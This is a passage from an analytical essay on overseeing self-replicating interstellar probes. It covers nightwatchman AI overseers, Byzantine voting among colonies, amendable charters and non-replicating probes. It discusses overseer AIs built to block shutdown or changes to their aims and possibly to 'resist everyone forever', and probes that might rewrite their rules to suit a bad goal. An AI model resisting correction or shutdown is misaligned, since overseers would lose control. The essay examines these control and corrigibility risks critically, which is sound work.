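Forethought asks for "100% reliability" and explains in a note that this means far less than one expected failure across all civilizations and the whole future. If designers accept 0.01 expected failures among 100 billion star systems over a billion years, each overseer's chance of failing in a given century must be below 10⁻²⁰. No test could demonstrate a rate that low. Forethought hopes for backups, error correction and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). Such a proof might well cover how an overseer copies itself, but it would not show that the specification is right, and "astronomical suffering" seems very hard to specify.

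Ord says in the reply to JordanStone that the true probability of failure has to be tiny, but people don't need to be equally certain that it is. If designers were 99 percent confident that a design practically never fails, they would be taking a single 1 percent gamble on the entire future. That is still a large gamble, but they wouldn't face a new 1 percent risk at each of 100 billion stars.

This is the danger behind Forethought's warning about a bug shared by identical overseers. Making the overseers all different raises the chance that at least one is flawed, as it does with software versions. It might be better to put two overseers of different design in each system and require both to approve a launch. If each design has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous launch, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing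 a safe launch, about 2 percent of safe launches would be refused, which seems a small drawback.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a proposal for a similar overseer on Earth, considers arrangements of this kind. An American and a Chinese system could oversee each other, or one system could choose an action, another check that it falls within the rules, and a third carry it out. The essay leaves open how two overseers would settle a disagreement. If they disagree about a launch, the launch can simply be refused, but the disagreement is harder to settle when one overseer wants to stop a disaster and the other objects.

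### Objections to the nightwatchman

The most serious objection is that an overseer could lock in a bad code. Forethought argues that the code should become final, if at all, only after careful reflection. It also argues that the alternatives lock in more, such as a single wise AI that makes every important decision in each star system. A narrow code does lock in less, but it can still do a lot of damage if it protects the wrong thing. Property rights are part of the code, so overseers would enforce whatever division of the stars people had agreed on before launch, even if later generations thought it unjust.

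Freedom and privacy would suffer too, because an overseer might have to monitor every large industrial facility and watch for attempts to disable its own sensors. Forethought replies that the overseer could limit enforcement to galactic-scale harms, and that AI systems with provably narrow duties may eventually be safer to trust than any government is today. Nobody knows how to provide such guarantees, and Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if they turned out to be impossible.

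Parrack, whose comment helped inspire the plan, long opposed strong space governance for fear of lock-in and tyranny, but changed position after considering that strong defenses might protect horrible civilizations as well as good ones, leaving nobody able to rescue the victims of a cruel colony. JordanStone calls the idea very authoritarian in tone and, in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, worries that a galactic enforcer could become corrupt, drift from its values, or cause the very disaster it exists to prevent. Commenters on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* add that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, and that even perfectly aligned AI might not be a better judge than an impartial human.

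Updating the overseers raises the same problem as recalling the probes, because someone entitled to change the code has to reach every overseer with a genuine order that it will obey. A vote by everyone would be slow. A proposal from the center of the galaxy takes about 50,000 years to reach the edge, the last votes take another 50,000 years to come back, and the result takes 50,000 more to go out. The faster fleet described earlier would go through 5,000 generations in those 150,000 years. A vote among colonies within 100 light-years of the center would take only 300 years, but the colonies in that small region would then decide for everyone else.

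Forethought also acknowledges that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant settlements beyond the reach of any message, so the last code to arrive will stay in force there. It doesn't expect to need updates about new dangers, because scientists will probably know which disasters are physically possible before anyone leaves. Even if they do, people could still have second thoughts about the code itself. Forethought also suggests that overseers switch themselves off once all reachable stars are settled and the galaxies have drifted out of contact. By then, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others, and switching off would end the surveillance, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering.

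### Voting among neighbors

Colonies could also correct one another, without a superintelligence in every system. JordanStone suggests in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* that if one civilization took more resources than the rules allow, several others could join forces to contain it, since all of them would have an interest in doing so. But a few might instead decide the limit is pointless and pool their resources, and JordanStone expects this to happen often among billions of civilizations.

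Before neighbors can act together they have to agree, and some of them may be faulty or lying. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who surround a city, with traitors among them. A faulty member may do anything, including tell different members different things. If messages carry no signatures, n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if

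n ≥ 3f + 1.

Seven colonies can therefore tolerate two faulty members, while three can't tolerate even one. Suppose colony A announces a verdict on a suspect to B and C, who then compare what they heard. A tells B to stop the suspect, but C reports that A said to leave it alone. B can't tell whether A or C is lying. If C is the liar, B should follow A, so B has to act on what A told it directly in either case. The same reasoning applies to C. But if A is the liar and gave them different verdicts, B votes to stop the suspect and C votes to leave it alone, so the two honest colonies disagree.

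Adding a colony, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what A told them, then follow the majority of the three versions they have. If A lied, the others report honestly, so they all hold the same three versions and reach the same result. If C lied, B and D each have two true versions and one false one, so they follow the true version.

The general method needs f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f faults, so seven colonies need three rounds to tolerate two faults. On one planet, these rounds take less than a second. Between stars, each round takes as long as a signal takes to cross the group. Suppose seven colonies surround a suspect, each 10 light-years from it and up to 20 from one another. News of the fault reaches them in year 10, they agree by year 70, and their order arrives in year 80. In the faster fleet, that is more than two generations after the fault. In Barlow's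 fleet, where distances are ten times as great, the order arrives after 800 years, just within the 1,000 years a colony spends building. Peer correction suits the same fleets as correction from home, but it still works when home is thousands of light-years away or gone.

Digital signatures make a stop order much quicker, because a faulty probe can no longer misreport what another probe sent. The suspect probe's stop circuit can store its neighbors' public keys and count signed votes by itself. If it requires four votes out of seven, three faulty neighbors can't stop a healthy probe, and the other four are enough to stop a faulty one. Each neighbor sends its vote as soon as it receives the evidence, so the probe could stop in year 20 instead of year 80. A faulty probe might send clean readings to half of its neighbors, so the neighbors should forward the signed readings they receive to one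 another. This can delay the stop by up to 20 years.

If the suspect has disabled its stop circuit, the neighbors have to send craft to stop it by force. At 0.5c, the craft would take 20 years to cover 10 light-years, by which time the suspect's system would have had decades to prepare. If Finnveden is right that defenders have the advantage, the neighbors would probably lose.

A more basic weakness is that the arithmetic assumes only a few members are faulty. If each colony has an independent 5 percent chance of being faulty, the chance of three or more faults among seven colonies is 0.38 percent. A group of 31 colonies can tolerate ten faults, and the chance of more than that is about 1 in 6 million. If there is also a 1 percent chance that every copy has inherited the same flaw, the risk rises to 1.4 percent for seven colonies and 1 percent for 31, so adding colonies hardly reduces it.

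A shared flaw can even turn the vote against healthy probes. Suppose a bad update reaches five of the seven colonies, and a broken receiver keeps it from the other two. The two healthy colonies then look faulty, and the majority may vote to stop them. This danger is considerable in a relay tree, because neighboring colonies often have the same parent and inherit its mutations. Designers could draw voters from different branches of the tree, but signals would have to travel farther and decisions would take longer. They could also let neighbors vote to stop a probe but never to change its software, so that a flawed majority can't spread its flaw.

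JordanStone quotes a suggestion by Jacob Watts for a system between oversight by peers and oversight by a nightwatchman. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a monitor built into each civilization's infrastructure deletes any information that doesn't concern a galactic danger and alerts others when it finds one. The monitor has little power itself, so if it fails, the colony loses its alarm but doesn't end up under a tyrant. Someone must still be close enough to respond to the alarm.

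### A charter that can change

A charter works even for a probe with no neighbors, because the probe carries the rules with it. Ord has long favored a common constitution for all settlements. It would forbid hostile acts toward other settlements, preparing advanced weapons for such acts, and seizing territory in inappropriate ways. A simple probe could check its plans against such a short list, but intelligent probes will have to interpret the text when they meet cases the drafters never imagined.

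*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* offers two ways to resolve such ambiguities on Earth. A panel of people could rule on them, with or without AI advisers, or the overseer could simulate a chosen panel and follow what its members would agree on. A probe could carry the simulation anywhere, even after the real panel had died. But a mutated probe might run a mutated simulation and accept its verdict without detecting the error. Neighboring probes could check for this by running the same case on their own copies and comparing results.

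The charter also needs an amendment procedure that will still make sense later. For Earth, the same essay would require a consensus of the major powers, without naming the United States or China, which might no longer matter in a hundred years. An interstellar charter probably shouldn't mention Earth at all. It could give the power of amendment to, say, two-thirds of the colonies that have exchanged messages in the past thousand years. Colonies that fall silent would then not be counted, so their silence couldn't block every change.

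Parrack hopes for definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" that are hard to change but can be amended as cultures evolve. JordanStone replied that a central position could broadcast amendments at light speed, like a software update. The follow-up post concedes that such a center is a dangerous single point of failure. Without one, two distant regions may amend the charter at the same time, and version numbers don't help because each region can issue its own version 12.

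Prohibitions are easier to combine than permissions. Suppose one region bans a type of reactor in year 0, and another region, 1,000 light-years away, bans launches above 0.5c in year 300. If every colony adds each valid ban to its list, both regions have both bans by year 1,300, whatever order the messages arrive in, and no central authority has to reconcile them. If one region instead permits something that the other forbids, the colonies in between receive contradictory rules and have to choose between them.

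A charter that only grows stricter would stay consistent, but its mistakes would accumulate. If the regions together have a 1 percent chance per century of passing a ban that cripples the fleet, the chance that they pass one within 10,000 years is 63 percent. Each ban could instead lapse after a few thousand years unless the colonies renew it. Banned activities would become permitted again only when a ban lapsed, so a faction couldn't quickly vote itself the right to replicate without limit. But a good ban might lapse while the colonies are out of contact, so the few most dangerous activities should probably stay forbidden permanently.

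### Waiting, or sending probes that can't copy themselves

Designers could also avoid much of the problem by launching later or launching less. Ord estimates that even a million-year delay would hardly reduce the number of reachable galaxies. Forethought would consider waiting until people are close to technological maturity, when they have developed nearly every technology that physics allows and know which dangers to guard against. A commenter on the proposal suggests expanding more gradually, with people increasing their resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and looking for failures at each step.

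Tests in the solar system could be quite realistic. Engineers could build a hundred small colonies on moons and asteroids, cut off all contact with Earth for ten years, and see whether the overseers, votes and charters keep working. They could still send someone to intervene if a colony failed. But even if none failed, the test would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent a year. At that rate, a colony would have a 95 percent chance of failing within a thousand years. Testing can expose bad designs, but it can't by itself justify trusting a design for the length of a galactic mission.

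Someone also has to enforce the wait, because rivals may launch early or in secret. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an overseer on Earth that would stop countries from sending probes to claim parts of space too soon. The essay imagines a treaty in 1700 that gave England the rest of the Milky Way in return for parts of Canada. Nobody would consider it binding today, because the signatories didn't know what they were giving up and couldn't speak for later generations. The same reasoning is an argument against writing a permanent code for the colonies now.

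Probes that can't replicate need much less oversight, and for nearby stars they may be almost as fast. The nearest 10,000 stars lie within about 85 light-years. If 100 probes a year left home at 0.5c, the last would leave after a century and arrive 170 years later, 270 years after the start. The faster self-replicating fleet, whose front moves at 0.33c, would need about 255 years to get as far. Replication matters only at much greater distances, because sending a probe to each of 100 billion stars at 100 launches a year would take a billion years.

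These probes have to be physically unable to copy themselves. An intelligent probe with a general-purpose factory might work out how to do it even if instructed not to. Giving the probe a camera and a transmitter but no mining equipment is a much better guarantee than instructions. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, by JordanStone, proposes harvesting energy with robotic outposts that contain no independent actors. These are harder to make safe, because an outpost on that scale needs a lot of industry.

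For the next few centuries of exploration, simple probes that can't replicate seem clearly the best choice. They can survey thousands of stars while people at home test the alternatives, and if one goes wrong, the problem is limited to that probe. Their main drawback is losing the chance to claim distant resources first, which matters only if someone else is trying to claim them.

### Who can still change the rules

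Under Forethought's plan, the colony remains correctable because the overseer can stop it. The overseer itself is corrigible only toward the legitimate authorities. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* says the overseer should block every attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. If the last people who could complete those procedures die, the overseer will resist everyone forever and keep obeying the last rules it received.

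Peers can keep correcting one another after launch, but they mostly correct departures from what the majority does. They could stop a mutant probe quickly but would not correct a mistake they all inherited from home. An amendable charter comes closest to preserving corrigibility, because somebody can always fix the rules. However, the colonies would make those changes, and possibly the probes themselves. If the probes share a bad goal, they may amend the charter to suit it.

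On balance, these arrangements let individual probes be corrected but largely give up the ability to correct the standard they are judged by. Designers can reduce this loss by choosing who inherits the power to amend that standard. In an inhabited region, the power could pass to the people living there, with a requirement that many star systems agree, so that no single colony can remove its overseer by vote. An uninhabited fleet may have no one suitable to inherit it, in which case the overseers could give up all their powers except blocking launches. If the code they enforce turns out to be wrong, the fleet would stop spreading, but the mistake wouldn't reach any new stars.
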